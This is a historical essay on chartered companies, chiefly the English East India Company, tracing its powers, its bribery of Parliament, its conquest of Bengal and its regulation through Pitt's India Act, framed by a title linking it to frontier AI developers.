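# Chartered companies that wielded sovereign power, and what they imply for frontier AI developers

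## What a chartered company was, and how a firm can coerce a state

A chartered company was a business that a monarch or parliament created through a charter, a formal grant listing the company's privileges. Merchants usually wanted a monopoly most, often over trade with a distant region for a fixed number of years. Some charters also let the company raise soldiers, make treaties and try criminals. The best-known example is the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600. It conquered Bengal in the eighteenth century and went on to rule most of India.

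Two American firms of the twentieth century have a similar reputation. People remember United Fruit, which grew and shipped bananas, for its part in the fall of an elected government in Guatemala, and ITT, a telecommunications company, for trying to undermine one in Chile. The worry behind all three stories is that a private firm might gain power over a state. That worry has returned with frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable general AI models.

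Of the three older firms, only the East India Company was a chartered sovereign. United Fruit and ITT were ordinary corporations with no right to wage war or govern. They worked through the US government and through concessions, contracts in which a government lets a firm hold land or run a railway or telephone network on agreed terms. Conclusions about the East India Company may therefore not apply to the other two.

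### What a charter granted

Elizabeth's charter of 31 December 1600 turned a group of London merchants into "one body corporate and politick". This gave the company what is now called legal personality, so it could own land, sue and be sued, use its own seal and outlive its members. ibiblio's *The Constitution of the First English East India Company*, a chapter from an older history of India, gives the rest of the terms. For fifteen years, the queen's other subjects needed the company's licence to trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope or the Straits of Magellan, and those who traded without one risked losing ship and cargo. The company could make by-laws and fine or imprison offenders, within the limits of English law. The Crown could revoke the charter on two years' notice if the trade proved unprofitable to the realm.

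In 1602 the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, chartered a rival, the Dutch East India Company (VOC, after its Dutch initials), and gave it much more power. According to *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009), the charter gave the VOC a monopoly for twenty-one years and let it build forts, keep soldiers, appoint governors and judges, and sign agreements with Asian rulers in the name of the States General. It also required governors, judges and soldiers to swear loyalty to the States General as well as to the company, required fleet commanders to hand in a written report after each voyage, and provided for a general audit every ten years that anyone could attend.

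A clause in the VOC's charter barred the Dutch state from using the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without its consent. Elizabeth, by contrast, had kept the right to hold back her company's ships if she needed them for her own service.

It is less clear how far the English company could fight in its early years. *The Rise of the Company-State*, an online guide to the two companies' founding documents, treats its lack of explicit powers of war and diplomacy in 1600 as a clear disadvantage against the Dutch. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, dates its power to wage war, using the Crown's ships, to that same year. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a right to fight with borrowed royal ships did not give the company an army. By Srivastava's dating, the company could raise its own forces and make peace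 with non-Christian rulers from 1661, took over Bombay in 1669 and could mint money from 1677. The English company therefore acquired its sovereign powers over about eighty years, while the Dutch company had most of them from the start.

In 1670, Charles II gave the Hudson's Bay Company a charter for the fur trade in what is now Canada, with no end date. The charter made the company "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of an enormous territory, in return for two elks and two black beavers whenever the king visited. The company could judge civil and criminal cases under English law, and make war or peace with any prince or people "that are not Christians". The king also ordered his admirals, sheriffs and justices to help the company whenever it asked.

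### Why rulers gave these powers away

Rulers chartered companies mostly because they could not afford to expand overseas themselves. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) starts from the weakness of European states at the time. Few could govern their own territory effectively, let alone project force across an ocean, and England had no permanent public debt until 1694. A ruler who wanted a fleet in the Indian Ocean had to find the money more or less up front. Granting a monopoly cost the treasury very little by comparison and gave investors a reason to put up the money instead.

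A voyage from Europe to Asia took about five months each way. Merchants had usually pooled their money for one voyage at a time, so a single failure could ruin them. A chartered company with permanent capital could survive the loss of a ship or a bad year for pepper. It could also spread the cost of forts and warships over many cargoes, which Phillips and Sharman think made its protection cheaper and more reliable than any protection unarmed traders could hire.

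Governments also had rivals to consider. Spain and Portugal had reached the riches of Asia and the Americas first, and the Dutch were fighting a war of independence against Spain. A charter could closely follow foreign policy, as it did in England. The London merchants first asked for privileges in September 1599, but in October the Privy Council, the queen's inner circle of advisers, turned them down because it hoped for peace with Spain and did not want to give new offence. The peace talks failed in 1600, and the merchants had their charter by the end of that year. A company was also useful in diplomacy because it was not quite the state. Its agents could act as humble petitioners to an Asian emperor without their own monarch losing face.

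Rulers had to give up control to get these benefits, and several kings refused. According to Phillips and Sharman, Portugal's king raised money for his Brazil Company by threatening Jewish converts with the Inquisition, and the company paid one dividend before it closed. French kings promised investors control of management and security for their capital, then broke every promise. Shares in the French companies became so unattractive that nobles could buy them as a way of paying off fines. Private investors put in large sums only where the ruler gave up control. That is a fairly strong argument that the English and Dutch governments deliberately left their companies independent, since the companies would otherwise have raised much less money.

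Phillips and Sharman call the result a company-state. Company-states were "quintessentially hybrid entities" that combined sovereign powers (war, diplomacy, taxation and criminal justice) with the profit motive and joint-stock ownership of a private corporation. A review of their book, *Outsourcing Empire*, on the history portal Clio-online credits the term to the historian Philip Stern, who was already describing the East India Company in these terms in 2008. Older histories tended to split the Company's life into a trading phase and an imperial phase, divided by the victory at Plassey in 1757. Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) argued that the Company had been a political body from early on, with its own courts, taxes and ideas about good government.

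The label "company-state" can exaggerate how powerful these companies were. Linda Colley, reviewing *Outsourcing Empire* in the London Review of Books, found a tension between the importance the book claims for company-states and its own evidence of "just how puny and ephemeral" many of them were. A charter is good evidence of what a ruler was willing to permit, but rather poor evidence of what a company could do. The VOC had 150 ships and 15,000 men by 1650, while the English company, with broadly similar powers on paper after 1661, rarely had more than a thousand troops in India before 1750.

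### How a firm gets its way with a state

Each of these firms dealt with at least two governments. A firm's home state is the one whose law creates it and to which it answers. A host state is any other state where it operates or sells. For the East India Company in 1700, the home state was England and the main host was the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India. For United Fruit and ITT, the home state was the United States, and the most relevant hosts here were Guatemala and Chile, respectively.

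Coercing a state means making its government do what it would otherwise refuse to do, by force, by threat or by withholding something it needs. The most direct way for a firm to do this is to use its own force. The VOC did so with little restraint, and it exterminated the inhabitants of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia.

A firm with no soldiers may still benefit from home-state intervention, meaning pressure or force that its own government applies to the host state and that serves the firm. The government may be acting for its own reasons rather than for the firm's sake, and much of the argument about Guatemala and Chile is over its motives.

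A firm can also withhold a service the host has come to need, or it can bribe officials. Bribery is not strictly coercion, since the officials agree for a price, but a firm can try both at once. The East India Company did so after it sent John Surman to the Mughal emperor Farrukhsiyar in 1715 to ask for trading privileges, the right to mint coins and firmer control of the towns around Calcutta. As Stern tells it, the embassy set out with 200,000 rupees' worth of presents, three hundred soldiers as a guard, and a clockmaker to maintain the clocks it was giving away. After a year and a half it had made no progress. The emperor agreed in 1717, after the embassy had continued to spend heavily on presents and the Company's officers in Bombay had renewed their threats to stop trading from the port of Surat and to end their convoys to Arabia.

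It is unclear whether the threats or the presents worked. The traditional story, which the Company's directors in London seem to have believed, was that the embassy succeeded because its surgeon had cured the emperor of an embarrassing illness. Stern does not choose between these explanations. Presents were also a normal part of business at the Mughal court, so it is hard to tell courtesy from bribery.

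Threats and presents are individual acts. Three slower mechanisms do more to explain why a government, especially the firm's own, so often fails to rein the firm in over the years.

Information asymmetry means that the firm knows facts that the government needs to supervise it but cannot easily obtain. The London managers of the Hudson's Bay Company once wrote to their agents in North America that, "being soe farr absent", they could not judge affairs there as well as the agents could, and so had to leave the trade to the agents' discretion. The Crown was further removed from the trade than the managers were, so it can hardly have known more about it than they did.

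A firm is indispensable when the government cannot replace what it supplies at an acceptable cost or speed. In 1683 the East India Company was in court against Thomas Sandys, a merchant who had planned a voyage to Asia without its licence. The Company argued that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts, soldiers and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. Sandys's side replied that this made the Company "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The Company won, although the court insisted that the Company's rights came from the king. The Company's argument was self-serving but hard to answer, because the Crown had handed over Bombay to the Company fourteen years earlier and had nothing comparable to put in its place.

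Capture means that the officials who should supervise a firm come to serve its interests, through money, careers, shareholdings or reliance on its advice. The VOC's charter created a risk of capture by making the company's supervisor a shareholder from the start. The company owed the States General 25,000 pounds for the charter, and the States General agreed to invest the sum in the company and share in its profits and losses. This does not prove that anyone was captured. The stake was less than half a percent of the starting capital of about 6.5 million guilders (the pound here was worth one guilder), and a shareholder also has good reason to want honest accounts.

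### Four questions for every case

Stories about companies that toppled governments tend to run several claims together, and four questions help to pull them apart:

1. Who wanted the outcome?
2. Whose force brought it about?
3. What would probably have happened without the firm?
4. What stopped the firm, if anything did?

The first two questions need separate answers because a firm can want a government gone, and say so in writing, without contributing much to its fall. If the soldiers or the money came from the home state, the case is evidence about the firm's influence over that state, and the remedy probably lies there too.

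The third question is the hardest because we can't observe what would have happened without the company. The best available evidence is usually what other people were already planning before the firm got involved, and what they did when their interests diverged from the firm's. In the case of the Surman embassy, a request, a threat and a great many presents came before the grant, but it is still unclear why the emperor agreed to it.

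The fourth question is about checks, meaning anything that limits a firm's power over a state, such as a law, an inspector, a rival company, a court, public exposure or a takeover. It matters whether a check existed only on paper or somebody managed to use it. The East India Company's charter let the king dissolve it on three years' warning. In February 1693, after what a text transcribed by Linguistic DNA calls the Company's "great Opposition" to a new settlement of the trade, the House of Commons resolved to ask him to do so. He did not, and the Company merged with a rival in 1709 and went on trading with Asia for more than another century.

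## The East India Company's rise to rule, 1600–1765

The East India Company started in 1600 with a charter and no land in Asia. By 1765 it was collecting the taxes of Bengal, one of the richest parts of India. It took Bengal by force from the province's ruler and the Mughal emperor above him. The Company never fought the British state, and relied in London on presents, loans and friends in Parliament. For much of the seventeenth century, it got rather little for its money there.

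### A monopoly the Crown kept breaking

Kings did not always honour the monopoly in the Company's charter. Bogart (2014) found in *Securing the East India Monopoly* that the government authorised interlopers, merchants who traded with Asia without the Company's licence, in 9 percent of the years from 1600 to 1701. James I licensed the first of them in 1604. In 1617, as king of Scotland, he chartered a Scottish East India Company, which the English company had to help buy out. Charles I went further and accepted £10,000 of stock in a rival syndicate, the Courteen Association. On their first voyage, its ships seized several Indian vessels. The Indian authorities blamed the East India Company, took its goods and imprisoned its agents.

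Kings also took money from the Company. In 1641 Charles I made it lend him its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, and about half of that was never repaid. The Company lent £50,000 to the republican government in 1655 and received a new charter in 1657. The Company lost the charter and nearly all the money when the monarchy returned in 1660.

Later payments worked better. The Company lent Charles II £40,000 in 1676, and that year he stopped lawsuits against it and confirmed its privileges, despite a campaign by interlopers, the wool trade and merchants trading with Turkey. In 1681 he was considering a proposal for a rival company when the Company's governor, Josiah Child, gave him 10,000 guineas. He rejected the proposal, and the Company gave a similar present every New Year until 1688. The king's brother James became a shareholder while the Company's case against the interloper Thomas Sandys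 was still in court.

It is hard to say whether the king or the Company had more power over the other. The Company paid because the king could ruin it, so the payments look more like extortion than capture. But the king also had a reason to keep the Company in business, since he would lose its yearly present if it failed. Bogart counts even the bribes of the 1690s as "fiscal extractions" from the Company, a description that is generous to the Company.

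### The bribery inquiry of 1695

The revolution of 1688 made Parliament much more powerful, so the Company now had to win over MPs as well as the king. In 1690 a group of interlopers raised £180,000 to influence Parliament and asked it to put the trade under a new company.

In March 1695 the House of Commons sent a committee to inspect the Company's books. British History Online's *Second parliament of King William*, a transcript of proceedings first printed in 1742, reports that the committee found an account for "special service". The Company spent £2,230 on this account in 1688 and 1689, £13,532 in 1690 and 1691, and £87,402 in 1692 and 1693.

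Most of this happened under Sir Thomas Cooke, the Company's governor. Members of the Company's governing committee told the inquiry that Cooke announced how much he had spent but not who had received it, and several called this a new practice. When Sir Benjamin Bathurst, a former governor, asked about one payment of £30,000, Cooke reminded him of his oath to keep the Company's secrets. Five of the men present when the Company approved the largest payments, including Cooke, were MPs, and the inquiry "did not think fit to examine them".

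The Commons then sent Cooke to the Tower of London, and he agreed to talk once Parliament promised him immunity. He had passed £10,000 to his deputy and believed it had gone to the king as a customary present. Another £12,000 went to a man who said his friends could speak to MPs. The largest sum, £40,000, went to Sir Basil Firebrace, a former interloper. Firebrace swore that nearly all of it was for himself, then admitted under further questioning that he had meant £10,000 for three politicians.

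Some of the methods were fairly inventive. Firebrace offered to fund MPs' purchases of Company stock and to take the stock from them at the end of the year if they did not like it, so they could keep any profit without risking a loss. The Company also agreed to pay £12,000 for a cargo of saltpetre that cost £2,000, even if the ship sank. The seller was an interloper, but one witness believed that the £10,000 profit was really for "some other Gentleman".

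The most senior man involved was the Duke of Leeds, who presided over the king's Privy Council. Firebrace gave notes for 5,500 guineas to a go-between, Charles Bates, and then found the duke "easy and willing" to help. The duke's servant collected the cash. After the inquiry began, Bates returned 4,400 guineas to Firebrace. The duke swore that he had taken none of the money. On 27 April the Commons voted to impeach him, which meant prosecuting him before the House of Lords, although one member asked, "By what Law is it a Crime to take Money at Court?" The servant disappeared, and on 3 May the king ended the session before the Lords could try the case.

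Bogart puts the gifts and bribes of 1692 to 1695 at about £200,000, nearly twice the total in the special service account. The gap probably comes from another £90,000 of Company money that Cooke had taken on his own notes, ostensibly to buy stock. He told Bathurst that it was meant to reward people if a bill passed, though some of the money may never have reached a politician.

The Company got a new charter from the king in October 1693, but not the Act of Parliament it wanted. Cooke said he "found no good Fruit" from the £12,000 he had spent on the Commons. Some of the most powerful men the Company tried to bribe refused, including the Earl of Portland, who was close to the king and was offered £50,000, and the Earl of Nottingham, who was offered 5,000 guineas. So the inquiry is good evidence that the Company tried to buy the government's support, but weaker evidence that it succeeded.

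### When did MPs own the stock?

Accounts of the scandal often add that many MPs were shareholders. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) describe both the scandal and the shareholdings in one footnote of *Outsourcing the final frontier*, which compares the Company with SpaceX. They write that the Company was discovered in 1693 to be paying prominent MPs and ministers £1,200 a year. They then write that MPs voted down a proposal to bring the Company "and its territories" under direct government control, and that nearly a quarter of MPs held stock that would have collapsed in value if the Crown had taken over.

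These are very likely two different periods. In the 1690s the Company had a few trading towns and hardly any territory worth taking over. A fight over its territories fits the years after the conquest of Bengal much better, so the shareholding figure probably belongs to the 1760s or 1770s, though Marcuzzi and Terzi give it no date of its own. The £1,200 also fits 1693 poorly, because it is close to the Company's yearly spending on special service in 1688 and 1689, before the large payments began.

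An MP could own Company stock openly for decades, whereas a bribe had to be hidden and repeated. According to Bowen's *The ‘Little Parliament’* (1991), until 1773 anyone with £500 of stock could vote at the General Court, the shareholders' meeting that had the final say in the Company. An MP with that much stock could therefore vote on the Company's policy as an owner and on its regulation as a legislator. But shareholders did not always protect the management. In the early 1770s, a few well-informed shareholders asked persistent questions at the General Court and exposed a group of directors who had been speculating in the Company's stock.

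### A lender the state would have to repay

In 1698, five years after the most expensive lobbying campaign in its history, the Company lost its monopoly to a rival syndicate that offered the government a larger loan. William III needed money to pay for a long war with France. The Company offered to lend £500,000 at 4 percent interest, while the syndicate offered £2 million at 8 percent and expected the Asian monopoly in return. Parliament took the larger sum, authorised a New East India Company and gave the old one until September 1701 to stop trading.

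The old company recovered by obstructing the new one's trade in Asia, getting several of its own people into the Commons in 1701, and negotiating a merger. In 1708 the two companies lent Queen Anne £1.2 million without interest, which brought the state's debt to them to £3.2 million. The merger took effect the next year, and by law the government could not cancel the united company's privileges unless it first paid off the debt. The company lent another £1 million in 1744, raising the debt to £4.2 million, which the government did not clear until 1793.

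The Company was indispensable in an unusually exact sense, because the price of getting rid of it was written into law. Edmund Burke, the politician who later became the Company's best-known critic, wrote in 1769 that such companies had become "like fiscal departments of government", and Marcuzzi and Terzi quote him in support of their argument. The Company depended on the state in turn, because having the state as its debtor made it look very safe and so let it borrow heavily from others.

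But the government had more choice than the law implied. In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool offered to take over the state's debt to the Company at a lower interest rate, in exchange for opening the trade to anyone who paid a fee. Parliament therefore had another possible lender, but the Commons rejected the plan by 223 votes to 138. The Company gave the king £200,000 and kept its monopoly until at least 1769. Bogart also thinks the Company was safer in the eighteenth century partly because the government had become better at raising money elsewhere and had less reason to raid it. On that view the loans mattered, but so did a more stable political system and the Acts of Parliament on which the Company's rights now rested, which were harder to undo than a royal charter.

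### Ten months for an answer

The directors in London also had difficulty controlling the Company. The voyage took five months each way, so they waited ten months for an answer to a question. Srivastava points out that the Company's men could start a major war and make peace in that time. The directors had to choose people they trusted and accept whatever those people did.

The directors also gave their employees in Asia, whom they called servants, the right to trade for themselves. *Between monopoly and free trade* (Erikson, 2014) credits this policy with much of the Company's success. But it made supervision harder, because London relied on reports written by men who had their own cargoes to think about. The directors seem to have been ambivalent about the policy. Of their ten committees, Bowen lists one for private trade and another for preventing it.

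The directors in London could punish the Company's servants, but only long after the event. In 1732 they dismissed the entire council that ran the Company's affairs in Bengal. Critics complained that even the threat of dismissal was weak, because shareholders elected the directors every year and a disobedient servant could hope his friends would be in charge by the time his case came up.

Parliament knew even less. Indian affairs had hardly come up at Westminster before 1750, and Bowen (2009) judges in *The policy-makers* that most politicians were poorly equipped to deal with the problems that reached them in the 1760s. The Commons finally set up a select committee on the Company, which admitted at the start of its *Report from the Select Committee*, published in 1773, that it could not get through everything the House had asked it to examine. By then the Company had controlled Bengal's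 taxes for eight years.

### The conquest of Bengal

The directors had long wanted territory. In 1674 they thought that Bombay could be "settled in the way of a colony". In 1689 they told their council there that revenue would "make us a nation in India". Without it, they wrote, the Company could trade only where no stronger power chose to stop it. These letters, which Srivastava collects, count against the old idea that the Company became a ruler by accident. They also show that the directors knew how weak it was. In the 1690s it still could not trade without the Mughal emperor's permission.

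The Company had both a reason and an opportunity to use force in Bengal. It set up a trading post at Calcutta by 1690, with a fort called Fort William. By the late 1720s, about a decade after the Surman embassy won its trading privileges, goods from Bengal made up 70 percent of the Company's trade. Meanwhile, the Mughal empire was breaking up into successor states, and the British and French companies were fighting each other in southern India.

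In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the new nawab of Bengal (nominally the emperor's governor but in practice an independent ruler), attacked Fort William and took Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, recaptured the town in January 1757 with the help of a Royal Navy squadron. He then agreed with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, that Mir Jafar would become nawab, and in June he defeated Siraj ud-Daulah at Plassey. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019), the victory brought the Company £2.5 million from the Bengal treasury and Clive £160,000. Clive's share was more than the Company had charged to special service in total between 1688 and 1693.

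Plassey gave the Company control over who ruled Bengal, but no formal right to govern it. That right came after the Company defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the province's taxes. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* attributes the Company's control of the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa to these two battles. Formally, the diwani was an office within the Mughal empire, and the emperor granted it as a favour, as Farrukhsiyar had done in 1717. But Shah Alam had just lost to the Company in battle, which makes his reason for agreeing much clearer than Farrukhsiyar's.

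For a while, the Company kept an Indian nawab as the nominal ruler of Bengal. Clive told the directors that the nawab would serve as cover, because other European powers might refuse to deal with the Company as ruler, but that "all revenues will belong to the Company". In 1765 he was blunter: "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name".

Most of the force that took Bengal belonged to the Company, which had about a thousand soldiers before 1750. Clive told Parliament that by 1769 it had fifty thousand, along with twenty million subjects and an income of between five and six million pounds a year. These figures are rough, since Clive had every reason to exaggerate and Srivastava puts the number of taxpayers at ten million. But the army certainly grew, and by 1800 it was bigger than England's own.

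The British state helped the Company at Calcutta and elsewhere. Crown and Company troops fought the French side by side in southern India until 1763. In 1757, government lawyers deciding how to divide the spoils implied that two wars were going on at once, the king's and the Company's. It is therefore a little too simple to say that a private firm conquered Bengal on its own. Bengal might not have stayed independent even without the Company, given the state of the Mughal empire and the French company's similar ambitions.

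The Company was a large but not dominant competitor in Europe's trade with Asia when it acquired an army and a tax base. England had about a quarter of that trade in 1650 and only a third in 1780, fifteen years after the diwani. Its share reached two-thirds in 1820, but by then the Company had lost its monopoly of the Indian trade and other British merchants accounted for part of the total.

### From a privilege to a right

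Conquest also seems to have changed what the Company thought it was entitled to. Srivastava studied this question using the records of all 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. The term "sovereignty" was not yet well established, and directors tended to speak of the Company's "rights" instead. Srivastava therefore read the minutes for claims to authority, however they were worded, and counted a discussion when the Company's sovereignty was an item on the agenda.

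In the directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775, the count rises around peace agreements with the French in 1753 and 1765 and with the Dutch company in 1761. It rises again after the diwani, from 1765 to 1767, and peaks in 1773, when Parliament passed a law to regulate the Company. Srivastava's explanation is that war "awakens" sovereigns. To sign a treaty or divide up territory, the Company had to state what it owned and on whose authority, and over time it stopped citing the Crown as that authority.

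The wording of the Company's petitions fits this account. In 1698, when the directors objected to the rival company, they appealed to their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In 1772, when they objected to a government bill, they appealed to their rights but not to privileges or inheritances. In a 1769 speech, Clive called the Company "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" and did not mention that anyone had delegated that sovereignty to it.

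The count is less decisive than the size of the archive suggests. It measures how often directors discussed the Company's authority, and a board facing a hostile bill would discuss its rights whatever it believed about their origin. The claim that this authority came to mean a right of the Company's own, rather than a privilege on loan, rests on a close reading of far fewer letters and petitions. Some older letters count against this claim, because in the mid-1680s, long before Plassey, the directors already held that the authority of Crown and Parliament extended "no farther than" England, Wales and Berwick-upon-Tweed. Srivastava also accepts that the petition of 1772 still relied on the charter.

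In the 1760s the Company had a province that paid taxes, which it had lacked in the 1680s. In 1767 the directors separated the profits of trade from the revenues of Bengal and claimed that the government had no right to a share of the revenues.

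## How Parliament took the Company's powers away, 1767–1874

The directors' claim to all of Bengal's revenue did not last the year. Britain had won the Seven Years' War in 1763 but was nearly bankrupt, and ministers hoped that Bengal's taxes would help pay off the war debt. According to *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012), the directors offered the Crown everything left after expenses in November 1766, in return for another 37 years of privileges and a yearly dividend of 15 percent. The shareholders thought this too generous to the state. In May 1767 they voted themselves a dividend of 12.5 percent, which would have used up much of the money. Parliament capped the dividend at 10 percent the next month, and the Company had to pay the government £400,000 a year.

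The agreement changed very little in Bengal. It did not settle who owned the province, partly because ministers did not want to govern it. In 1769 the Company promised to keep up the payments and in exchange got permission to raise its dividend to 12.5 percent. The government now had its own reason to want high taxes in Bengal, and so less reason to ask how the Company collected them.

### Famine and the crash of 1772

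The rains failed in Bengal from August 1769 to January 1770, and famine followed. Bengal had lived through droughts before, but the Company had made this one much more dangerous by raising tax collection from about £600,000 in the year before the diwani to £2.5 million two years after it. When food ran short, Company employees bought up rice to sell at a profit. At the start of the famine a rupee bought 120 seers of rice (a seer weighed about two pounds), and by June 1770 it bought three. The Company spent 90,000 rupees of its yearly revenue of more than 17 million on relief. In February 1771 its council in Calcutta reported that it had increased the revenue despite "the great severity of the late famine".

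Nobody knows how many people died. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal soon afterwards, put the number at ten million, about a third of the population. The historian Rajat Datta has more recently suggested 1.2 million. In London, the shareholders raised their dividend three times between December 1769 and March 1771.

The Company could not afford those dividends. In 1770–71 it spent £3.2 million in Bengal, 50 percent more than it took in there, and it covered part of the gap by borrowing locally from employees who had made fortunes there. In return, it gave them bills of exchange, which were written promises of payment in London. The Company used the money to buy goods, which it had to sell in London in time to pay the bills. By 1772 it owed more than £1.5 million on these bills. It also had 18 million pounds in weight of unsold tea in its warehouses, largely because American colonists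 were boycotting tea in protest at a tax.

In June 1772 Alexander Fordyce, a London banker who had bet on the Company's shares falling, disappeared, leaving debts of £550,000. The Ayr Bank in Scotland, to which he owed much of the money, collapsed, and another thirty banks failed in less than three weeks. The Company found it hard to sell its goods or to borrow. In July it asked the Bank of England for £400,000. Two weeks later it asked for another £300,000, but the Bank could find only £200,000. The Company was already late in repaying an earlier loan of £300,000, and it owed the government nearly £1 million in taxes. In August the directors secretly told ministers that the Company needed at least £1 million.

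Ministers could not easily let the Company fail. If it did, the government would probably lose the unpaid taxes and the £400,000 a year, and the Bank of England would lose money in the middle of a banking panic. The state still owed the Company £4.2 million from old loans, so the Company's creditors would have had a claim on that debt. Many MPs also held Company stock. Marcuzzi and Terzi quote the politician Thomas Pownall, who thought the Company's collapse would mean "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire". These reasons for keeping the Company alive applied even though, by 1772, it was doing badly at both trade and government.

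In 1773 the Company needed money so badly that Parliament could set terms. The fear of its collapse therefore helped make changes to its constitution possible, although Marcuzzi and Terzi think that this fear protected the Company against them.

### The rescue and the Regulating Act of 1773

The Company first tried to reform itself. It sent three supervisors to Bengal, but their ship sank with everyone on board. Late in 1772 it planned to send another group, but Parliament passed a law to stop them from sailing. MPs had been investigating the Company since April. Reports of the famine had shocked them, and quite a few had lost money when the share price fell in 1769.

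The directors asked for a loan of £1.5 million. Parliament lent £1.4 million and limited the dividend to 6 percent until the Company repaid it. It also passed the Regulating Act, which changed how the Company governed both India and itself. The directors protested that the bill would "annihilate at once the powers of the East India Company". Srivastava found in their minutes that they said they would rather go without the loan, but they had nowhere else to get the money.

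The Act put a governor-general in Calcutta, with authority over the Company's governments in Bombay and Madras. Hastings got the post, at £25,000 a year. He had to work with a council of five, including himself, and Parliament nominated three of them. (Srivastava gives the Company the majority, but Robins's account, used here, fits the years of quarrelling that followed much better. In 1780 Hastings fought a duel with Philip Francis, one of Parliament's nominees.) The Act also set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta and made any official who took a present forfeit twice its value. The Company had to show the government the letters it received from India, so ministers regularly saw information they had previously had to ask for.

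Parliament also tried to calm the shareholders' meetings. Rich shareholders had been splitting their stock into £500 lots, each of which carried a vote, and lending them to friends. Robert Clive created more than 220 voters this way in 1763 to protect his income from Bengal. The Act raised the stockholding required for a vote to £1,000, which disenfranchised 1,246 of the Company's 2,153 shareholders, and it gave the largest shareholders up to four votes each. The Victorian historian J. R. Seeley wrote in *The expansion of England* that this cut through "the root of corruption". Robins thinks it made things worse, because a few men returning rich from India could now take over the Company more easily. Robins's view seems more accurate, since the men the Act was meant to control were among those best able to afford the larger stockholdings.

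In India, the Company's servants could still ignore orders from above. In Madras, members of the council arrested their own governor, George Pigot, when he tried to stop them and their friends from collecting private debts out of the taxes of Tanjore, a neighbouring kingdom. He died in captivity in 1777, and a court in England let his captors off with a £1,000 fine. Parliament also had trouble removing Hastings. In June 1782 it called on the directors to dismiss him for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August, but by October he was doing better in a war against the Marathas, a confederacy that ruled much of western and central India. The directors then changed their minds because the period was "so critical".

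Punishing individuals was no easier. A Commons committee concluded in May 1773 that Clive had acquired his fortune illegally, but his friends amended the motion against him, and MPs instead praised his services to the country. Two Armenian merchants, Gregore Cojamaul and Johannes Rafael, did win damages from Harry Verelst, Clive's successor as governor, who had imprisoned them without charge for over five months in 1768. They sailed to London and sued after the Company's directors dismissed their petition. By 1777 English courts had ordered Verelst to pay £9,700 to them and a third merchant. Lawsuits were a real check, but only for people who could afford to travel to London and spend eight years on a case.

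### Adam Smith's case against merchants as rulers

The Company was one of Smith's main targets in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought it a "strange absurdity" that a joint-stock company should hold sovereign powers at all.

Smith objected mainly to the Company's incentives. A ruler who lives on taxes has some reason to want a country to grow richer, but a merchant with a monopoly wants to buy cheaply and keep competitors out. Smith thought the Company had therefore limited Bengal's output to "what is barely sufficient for answering the demands of the company". Its servants had even less reason to care about the place, he argued, since they meant to make a fortune and go home, after which they would be "perfectly indifferent though the whole country was swallowed up by an earthquake".

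Smith did not expect the shareholders to put this right. People bought the stock partly for influence over jobs in India, which he called "the appointment of the plunderers of India". A rich shareholder had at least as much use for that influence as a poorer one, so making votes more expensive was unlikely to help. Smith added this passage to a later edition, after seeing how the Regulating Act worked. He wrote that the Act had produced only a "momentary fit of good conduct" and that the Company was now "in greater distress than ever".

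Smith wanted Parliament to open the trade to everyone and to accept that the Company would never be fit to govern. His account of the famine is less convincing. He thought the Company servants' "improper regulations" of the rice trade had perhaps turned a shortage into a famine, and concluded that governments should leave the grain trade alone. As early as 1783, some of the Company's own officials were using his writings to argue against giving out food.

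### Fox's bill and Pitt's India Act

By 1783 the Company was in trouble again. Haider Ali, the ruler of Mysore in southern India, had badly defeated its army in 1780, and the war had nearly emptied the Bengal treasury. The directors' refusal to dismiss Hastings had also drawn Parliament's attention back to the Company. In November Charles James Fox, one of the leading ministers, introduced a bill to replace the Company's government with a council that the ministry would appoint.

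Edmund Burke had helped to write the bill. Ten years earlier he had defended the Company's charter against Parliament, at a time when he and his relatives had lost heavily on its shares. The directors now used much the same defence. They said that the bill would seize their property, and that territory they had gained by negotiating with Indian rulers belonged to the Company, not the state.

Burke answered that the Company's supporters were misusing the idea of chartered rights. He said Parliament should be very reluctant to interfere with charters that protect people against power, but the Company's charter shut other people out of a trade and gave the Company power over millions more. He argued that Parliament had granted this power in trust and could take it back if the Company abused it. He also told MPs that anything that protected India from oppression would protect the British constitution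 from corruption.

Smith complained that merchants had the wrong incentives to govern well, which would apply even to an honest company. Burke complained that nobody could call the Company to account. His argument would apply equally to a badly supervised minister, and this was the weak point of Fox's bill. Jobs in India were a quick way to get rich, so whoever gave them out could win a great deal of loyalty in Britain. Opponents said that the bill would give this patronage to Fox and his party. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the ministry fell.

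The new prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, got a milder bill through Parliament in 1784 with the Company's consent. It created a Board of Control, whose six commissioners had the final say over how the Company governed India. The directors kept their charter, the trade and the right to make appointments. The Act also forbade the Company to "pursue schemes of conquest and extension of dominion in India".

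The directors applied parts of the Act rather loosely. It required them to cut unnecessary posts in India, but they said it was difficult, and often impossible, to tell what the posts were worth. So they left the first draft of the cuts to Hastings, whose government had handed out many of the posts. In July 1785 the council in Bengal told a Maratha ruler that nobody should read the new Act as weakening its "actual authority".

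The ban on conquest failed. The Company went to war with Mysore in 1789 and again in 1798, and conquered it in 1799. Under Lord Wellesley, governor-general at the turn of the century, the Company also annexed Tanjore, took over the Carnatic in the south-east and seized land from the Marathas. The Board of Control may have learned of some decisions too late to stop them. But it belonged to a government that was at war with France for much of this time and had its own reasons to want more of India, so it is hard to attribute all of this expansion to the Company evading its supervisors.

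### The trial of Warren Hastings

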